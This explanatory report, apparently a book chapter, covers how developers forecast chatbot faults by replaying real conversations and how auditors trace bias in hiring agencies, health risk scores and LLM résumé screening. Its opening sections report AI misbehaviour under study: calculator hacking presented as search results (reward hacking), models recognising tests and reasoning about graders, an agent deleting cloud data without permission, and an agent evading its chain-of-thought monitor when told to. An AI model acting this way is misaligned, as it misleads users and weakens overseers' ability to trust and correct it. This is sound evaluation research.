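| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

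The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple, which the no-change assumption missed. It forecast that statements of invented facts would halve, but they became more common. The average score gives more weight to common faults. These two results almost cancel out in that score, and the simulation's error on calculator hacking leaves it slightly behind the no-change assumption.

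The simulation's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This favours simulation, because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large rise can't be sure whether it reflects a real change in the model or an artefact of the simulation.

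The last two rows of the table are the categories closest to the GPT-4o episode. In both, the simulation forecast a small fall but the rate rose, by a factor of about 2.5 for emotional reliance. These results give little reason for confidence that the method would have prevented that release, although GPT-4o was not among the models studied and the open-ended audit might have detected its flattery. The forecasts may have been wrong because the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model, while reliance may develop over many replies. However, preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

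### Calculator hacking

The table's third row describes a fault in which the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user could think the answer came from a web source when the model had only calculated it. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what its developers meant the score to encourage.

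Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found that it would have revealed the fault before release, even if nobody had been looking for it. This is the best evidence for the audit step, but it is also the only example, because OpenAI knew of no other significant new fault in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is unknown whether the audit would detect something rarer or better hidden.

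The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. The model and the users' messages matched real use, so any large remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, which includes the software that generates the replies and the tools the model can call. They also compared replays of GPT-5.2 conversations with replays of GPT-5.4 conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users asked.

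Changes in users' requests caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so flaws in the simulated environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. This explanation is plausible because calculator hacking is a misuse of a tool. It is also encouraging, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask in the future. Only forecasts for later models can confirm that the correction worked.

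Even a perfectly realistic simulation would miss very rare faults, because it samples a limited number of messages. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still have to search for rarer faults with prompts designed to provoke them.

### Why models recognise ordinary tests

A test result is misleading if the model behaves well only because the prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for ordinary tests, which included coding problems, a mathematics contest and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

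The classifier's reasoning referred mostly to format. Test prompts read like exam questions or request a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation has few of these signs because it contains a message somebody wrote for their own purposes and the exchange that led up to it. The real conversations that the model mistook for evaluations came largely from people who were testing its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

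A model that can identify a test when prompted won't necessarily act on that during the test. The researchers therefore also searched the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade the reply. This reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays, but in 62% of cases in the tests for deception and sabotage and 76% in tests for reward hacking. The rate was only 1.5% for the mathematics contest, which every model can recognise as a test. Recognition probably does little harm there, but in safety tests a model's behaviour could depend on whether it expects somebody to check.

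Replays are less convincing when the model is an agent that runs commands and edits files. An unreleased agent could do real damage on live systems, so OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable, but the gap is much wider than it was for ordinary chats.

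The simulation's main finding was that Astra took fewer seriously unwanted actions than Sol, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags for such actions and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%, which suggests that test awareness did not produce the improvement. But this check detects only awareness that a model writes down, and the system card also reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

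### Replaying public conversations

Independent researchers can't normally sample a company's private logs, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free use of older ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their chats without names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three of the GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given fault less often in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

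Two members of the team extended the work to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though they predate the fault. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that depend on tools or long tasks as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting, so they are unlikely to reveal faults that arise midway through a long task.

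Public conversations can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The match surprised Sheahan and Carroll because Petri uses invented scenarios about high-stakes misconduct. They suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary quality. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from OpenAI, its developer. Using another judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

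Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecast rates only against OpenAI's traffic, and WildChat also came from people using OpenAI's models. A researcher forecasting another company's fault rates this way has no evidence yet of how large the errors will be.

### Analysing live conversations

After release, a developer's own logs are the most direct evidence of what its chatbot does. They contain far more conversations than employees could read, and many are private. Developers commonly address both problems by removing names and account details automatically, having a language model label the conversations, and giving staff only the totals. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, since a detailed account of a family quarrel may identify the person who wrote it, but far fewer people see the text than if staff read samples.

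After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations to estimate how many users might be in distress, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares correspond to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are estimates from text rather than diagnoses, and they don't show that the chatbot caused the distress.

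Earlier that year, OpenAI's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Log searches and formal tests find only the kinds of problem that somebody has chosen to look for, so developers also need a way for complaints to reach the people who make that choice.

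Developers can also monitor every interaction instead of a sample. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended automated monitoring to all external use in which the model calls tools. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, because some misconduct looks like an honest mistake when judged by actions alone. In adversarial tests, the model sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. This monitoring covers much more than an occasional study of chat logs, but it is designed to catch agents that exceed their instructions and might miss a chatbot that treats some users worse than others.

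### Have these methods found unequal treatment?

In the published study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 categories of behaviour, none of which measures whether a chatbot treats groups of users differently. One category covers hateful content about protected groups, but a chatbot could avoid such content and still give women simpler answers than men. The study also reports each fault rate for all users together, so the results would not show whether a fault mainly affected one group.

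In an earlier OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) replayed prompts to look for unequal treatment. They took the first message from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies while changing only the user's name, much as researchers do with paired résumés. ChatGPT can store a name from an earlier chat, and at the time it had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations.

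Their example is a request for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. For a user called Anthony, about 95% of the replies were about engineering. For Ashley, only about half were. Since replies vary from one attempt to the next, a single pair can match a stereotype by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If p is the share of education replies for Ashley and q the share for Anthony, the result is

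p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q,

which here is roughly 50% − 5%, or 45%. A chatbot that ignored the name would score zero, however often it chose education.

A second language model, GPT-4o, compared the replies, so employees did not have to read private chats. In 100,000 random conversations with GPT-4o mini, Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes affected well under 1% of replies on average in each of nine subject areas. They were most common when users requested a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models tested, had the highest rate. Style also differed slightly. GPT-4o rated the reply to a female name as using more general, everyday language than the reply to a male name in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

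These findings are most reliable for gender. On a set of 50 reply pairs, the grading model's judgements of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters (1 is perfect agreement). For racial stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 when comparing Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. A low rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users could therefore mean that the grader missed them. Human raters also agreed only weakly with the grader's judgements about simple language. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe today's chatbots.

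Changing the user's name tests whether a chatbot treats identical messages differently. But people from different groups also write differently and raise different subjects, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, and a chatbot that gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect would pass their test. Deployment simulation could help, because a developer could apply the same frozen graders separately to conversations in each language or dialect without knowing anybody's name. Dividing the conversations this way would soon make the samples small, however. If 10,000 of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations were in one language, and one reply from each went to the grader, even a fault as common as calculator hacking would appear only three or four times on average.

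## How do auditors trace unfair outcomes through an organisation's records?

A job agency may have records of whom it considered for each vacancy, whom it shortlisted and who got the job. Auditors with access to these records can look for the stage at which one group starts to fall behind, though finding out why is usually harder. The agency can't run five years of hiring again to see what changes, as a chatbot developer can by putting an old message through a new model.

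### Following people from stage to stage

An auditor starts by listing every point at which a person or program decides who goes forward. In hiring, these include the employer's wording of the job advert, the search terms a recruiter types, the software's ranking, the recruiter's choice among the results and the employer's final decision. For each point, the auditor notes who decides and what record they leave.

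Auditors next compare the people who enter the process with the people who could have entered it. If women make up half of a city's job seekers but a third of an agency's register, the agency could treat everyone on the register equally and still fail many women. Selection rates can't show this because they are calculated only from people already on the register.

The auditor then calculates selection rates and impact ratios at every stage, counting only the people who reached that stage and using the same comparison group throughout. Multiplying the stage ratios gives the ratio for the whole process. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it because women's chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the men's. Equal selection rates overall don't prove that every stage was fair, because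 a ratio of 0.8 at one stage and 1.25 at the next multiply to 1.00.

Totals can also hide unequal treatment within categories. In this invented example, an agency considers men and women 1,200 times each:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Well-paid jobs | 60 of 600 (10%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 0.75 |
| Low-paid jobs | 180 of 600 (30%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 0.75 |
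| All jobs | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both kinds of job, yet the totals are identical because the agency shortlists more freely for low-paid jobs and mostly considered women for those.

Comparing women with men inside each pay category misses any unfairness in how people entered those categories. If the agency steered women towards low-paid vacancies, the ratios of 0.75 don't reflect it. So the auditor needs to report who enters each category as well as what happens to them there.

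The auditor also needs to examine combinations of traits, such as age and sex, as Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam before its welfare pilot. But two sexes, five age bands and three regions of origin already make 30 groups, and some will be tiny. Finally, the auditor repeats the calculations for each year, because a five-year average can hide a gap that has recently opened or closed.

### An audit of Barcelona's job agency

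Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries in the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for 20 jobs appears 20 times.

Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words. The analyst enters these into TalentClue, a recruitment platform owned by an outside company, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist and sends it to the employer, who interviews and decides. The available filters included sex and age. Analysts kept no record of which filters or search words they used, or of why they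 preferred one candidate to another.

Measured from one end of the process to the other, there was no clear gender gap. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply a hiring ratio of 0.93. Nor were women missing at the start, since they made up 47.6% of the city's labour force. The gaps appeared in the shortlisting:

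| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The mid-salary ratio fails the four-fifths rule and the high-salary ratio passes it, but the two results are similar. Women were clearly less likely than men to reach a shortlist in both of these bands, but not in the lowest band.

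Another gap arose earlier, when the agency matched candidates to vacancies. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women might look for work in sectors that pay less, so Galdón-Clavell compared salaries within each of 20 sectors. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

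The largest gender disparity is between non-binary candidates, whose shortlisting rate was 3.51%, and men, whose rate was 11.89%, a ratio of 0.295. Only 10 of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates led to a shortlisting, whereas the men's rate would have produced about 34. Even if the entries were independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.53. They may not be independent, because a few people considered for many jobs could account for most of them. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the result indicative. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This adds little evidence, because the agency recorded forwarding for only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries, and at that rate 285 entries would produce one or two cases.

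### What the missing records leave open

The records contain no information about candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience. An analyst who shortlisted fewer women for full-time jobs may have discriminated against them, or the men may have had more of the experience employers asked for. Level of education, the one related fact in the data, shows how much such differences could matter. Candidates with higher education were shortlisted about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work, and women were the majority in several of the more educated categories. A preference for less educated candidates would therefore have lowered women's shortlisting rate even if no analyst had considered gender. That preference might still be indirect discrimination if the jobs didn't justify it, but it would need a different remedy.

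Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide who is matched with which vacancy. But the paper also suggests that shortlisting rates fell because the number of applications grew, and it labels the salary bands by the role each person "applied to". If candidates did apply for particular jobs, their choices may explain part of the gap.

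The finding of no overall gap depends on the weakest data. Barcelona Activa does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist, so an unknown number of hires are missing. If the recorded hires are representative, employers must have hired shortlisted women at a somewhat higher rate than shortlisted men, which would have offset part of the earlier gap. If they aren't, auditors can't tell from these records whether men and women were hired equally.

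Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%, according to the paper. This could distort the ratios if, for instance, analysts completed a profile only once they were interested in the candidate. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It lists more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, so at most about 3% of the 497,000 can lack a gender. Perhaps the 24% refers to a larger set of records from which the 497,000 were drawn. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands can't cover all the entries. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of 242 non-EU candidates. Even one person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. The ratios for country of origin are better left unused until someone corrects them.

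Galdón-Clavell tested many combinations of sex with age, sector, salary, contract and education, some of which would look unequal by chance. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce a significant salary gap in about one sector in 20. The paper found significant gaps in 12 sectors, far more than chance would explain. Single results picked from a long list are more likely to be due to chance. Women aged 46 to 55 had a shortlisting ratio of 0.77, the worst of any age group. The paper describes a gap that widens with age, but the ratios for the younger groups are 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93, which is not a steady decline.

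The data include no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The paper's summary presents this as evidence of exclusion, but its detailed discussion includes the possibility that the data were cut off at a certain age. A cut-off seems likelier, because even severe discrimination would normally leave a few older people on a public register over five years. If they had registered at even a hundredth of their share of the labour force, there would be nearly 800 entries. The agency could quickly settle the question by searching its live system for anyone aged 55 or over.

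The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points if women's rate had stayed the same fraction of men's. The gap narrowed further because women's relative position also improved. Assuming roughly equal numbers of each sex, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so the process would have failed the four-fifths rule in 2017 and passed it in 2022. The 2017 gap is based on only four months of records, and Galdón-Clavell found no documented change to the process that would explain the improvement.

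Galdón-Clavell works at the auditing firm Eticas.ai and used its method. The paper concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously and says that outside evaluators can support this, a service that firms like Eticas.ai could sell. A European Union research project funded the audit, and the paper discloses most of its limits. But nobody outside the firm appears to have checked the calculations, and the conflicting figures suggest that an independent check is needed.

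### When the vendor keeps its method secret

Neither Barcelona Activa nor the auditors could find out how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The company did not tell them how it weighted different information or share the results of any fairness tests. The platform also returned only the profiles that matched a search, and nobody kept a record of the people it left out. The auditors could not tell from the records whether a woman missing from a shortlist had ranked low in TalentClue's results or whether the analyst had seen her profile and passed over it.

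This leaves the agency responsible for results it can't explain or easily correct. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies demand documentation, test results and operating data before they buy such a system, when they still have some bargaining power. Analysts should also record their search terms and filters, which requires no cooperation from the vendor and would have let the auditors check whether anyone had filtered candidates by sex or age.

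### A health score with the wrong label

Auditors can learn much more when they know what a system was trained to predict. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. They had the software's inputs, its scores and its label (the outcome it was trained to predict), along with patients' medical records and insurance claims. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

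The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker on average. At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Tests also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with equal scores.

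The cause was the manufacturer's choice of label. It had trained the software to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year and treated that as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software scored Black patients as needing less. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the lower spending, such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

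### Why an accuracy check would have passed the score

An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs, the score's own label, would have found the score well calibrated for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

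A hypothetical example shows why greater accuracy could not have helped. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of spending a year in group A and $2,000 in group B, and the software predicts every patient's costs perfectly. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, patients need four illnesses to get in from group A and five from group B. A group B patient with four illnesses has a predicted cost of $8,000 and is left out, while an equally ill group A patient is admitted. Measured against the cost label, the false positive rate, false discovery rate and share of true cases missed are still zero in both groups, because every prediction is correct.

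To find the fault, an auditor needs a separate measure of what the programme is meant to address. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. But even a medical label can be skewed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. When the researchers also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes, the model's scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to have their diabetes diagnosed. Giving the model each patient's race did not solve this, because it still learned from the same diagnoses.

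The same problem could affect the count of chronic illnesses in the hospital study. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often than White patients', the real gap at a given score was larger than the recorded 4.8 illnesses against 3.8.

### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores, using records they had held back from training:

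| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. However, the group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

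The paper's summary reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a real model has to predict, so 26.7% is the better guide to what a new label can achieve.

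Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, so sicker patients were available at the same scores.

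Illness is a better label than cost for a programme meant to help sick people, but the ideal label would be how much the programme would help each patient. Someone with five stable illnesses may gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with one badly managed illness. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and testing this would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

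When a developer has only the flawed label, the choice of inputs still matters. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to show that leaving out some inputs can make a score more accurate about patients' health and more equitable. For example, an input may help predict spending mainly because it reflects how easily a patient gets care. Without it, the model relies more on signs of illness.

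### What followed the study

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study reports only a hope of including such improvements in a future version.

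The product was Impact Pro, from the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group. Government Technology reports that New York State's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) notes that the company defended the product.

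A US federal regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, now forbids health organisations from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure traits such as race, sex or age. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. But its racial gap came from using cost as the training label. A score trained on costs without any of those traits as inputs could have the same gap, and hospitals would have no duty to identify it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to notice the gap before the ban could be enforced.

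US hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the software they buy, because the government plans to abolish a disclosure rule. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool the software offers. These include the data the tool learned from, how the developer validated it and its known limits (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label when it wrote to the government about the plan.

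In October 2026 the government went ahead with a rule that removes the requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says the wider package will reduce the burden on developers and give them more time to support health providers. Most of the package takes effect in late December. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they negotiate a contract. The most useful question about a risk score is what outcome the developer trained it to predict.

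## How can outsiders test a system they cannot inspect?

Outsiders can test a system by giving it inputs and recording the outputs. Rejected job applicants, journalists and university researchers usually can't see the model, its training data or the operator's records. They also lack the bargaining power of a hospital, which can ask a software company what its risk score predicts before signing a contract.

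In a paired test, a researcher submits pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. If one version succeeds more often than chance would explain, the sign affects the decision. Researchers can also set up test accounts that imitate different kinds of user to check whether, for example, the gender in a profile changes what a person sees. A researcher can also become a platform's customer, for instance by buying job advertisements. Because the researcher makes all the advertiser's choices, a skewed audience must come from the platform or from other advertisers competing for the same users.

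### A paired test with numbers

Economists first used paired tests on human employers. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the same design to test 14 language models.

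They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview, and it saw one applicant at a time. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023:

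| Model's answers | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| Same answer for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the White name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The advantage for White names is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The pairs with matching answers can't help determine whether this is chance, because both names did equally well. If the model had no racial preference, the other 1,396 pairs would be like coin tosses, and the White name would have done better in about 698 of them, give or take 37, but it did better in 953.

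McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse matched results like these. Write b and c for the two counts of split pairs. The test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 = 186,

and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 95% margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of pairs. That comes to 0.3 points, so the gap is probably between 1.8 and 2.4 points. Both formulas treat the pairs as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements, and got the same range.

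Ignoring the pairing would make the result much less precise. If the model accepted half of all applicants, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points instead of 0.3, because differences between jobs and between applicants would add noise.

The size of a callback gap also means little without the overall callback rate. In Boston and Chicago the gap was about 3.2 points, but only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names got a callback, so their impact ratio was 0.67. With callback rates of 80% and 83.2%, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule.

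A small average gap between groups can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 percentage points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. These figures imply that the answers favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Some of the differences may reflect the particular names rather than race. A researcher can estimate how many by also comparing pairs of names from the same racial group.

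### Résumé audits that disagree

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later methods of refining models reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

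Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding detail to a hiring prompt can create a racial gap where a simple test shows almost none. All their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, four freely downloadable models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from Meta's careers page, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

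GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text from Meta when they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they were told to reason before answering, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text was the cause, but removing it made little difference, so the cause remains unknown.

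An employer could not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations one by one. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning.

A more recent audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage for men. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior personnel expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

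These versions also described the candidates differently. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on 300 résumés and four models, in which they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one of the four in the expert's. Much of the original gap is therefore a response to wording. That might still matter to an employer, since real résumés differ in the same way, but it is not evidence that the model reacted to gender alone.

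### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. A model could recommend more women for interview and still estimate lower salaries for them, perhaps because its training text reflects real differences in pay. The results agree on GPT-3.5, which both teams tested. It favoured men for interviews and estimated higher salaries for them.

The choice of names matters because a name can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship. If a test uses only a few names for each group, one unusual name can distort the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. They also checked whether four models could recognise the groups from the complete résumés. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified White versions only 8% of the time, and otherwise they mostly answered that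 they couldn't tell. The study's comparisons with White candidates are therefore partly comparisons with candidates of no apparent race.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of six downloadable models in which assertive, competitive language in the advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, and language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered those of non-White candidates. But the prompts stated each candidate's group, and the audit found that this label accounted for most of the effect. The gaps might be smaller if the model had to infer race or gender from a name.

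A paired audit supports a conclusion about one version of a model, tested with particular prompts, names and jobs, but not a general claim that language models discriminate against women or against men. An employer should test the prompts and job advertisements it uses, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. These audits also tested the underlying models directly, so they don't show how a commercial hiring product that combines a model with other software would behave.

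### Test accounts

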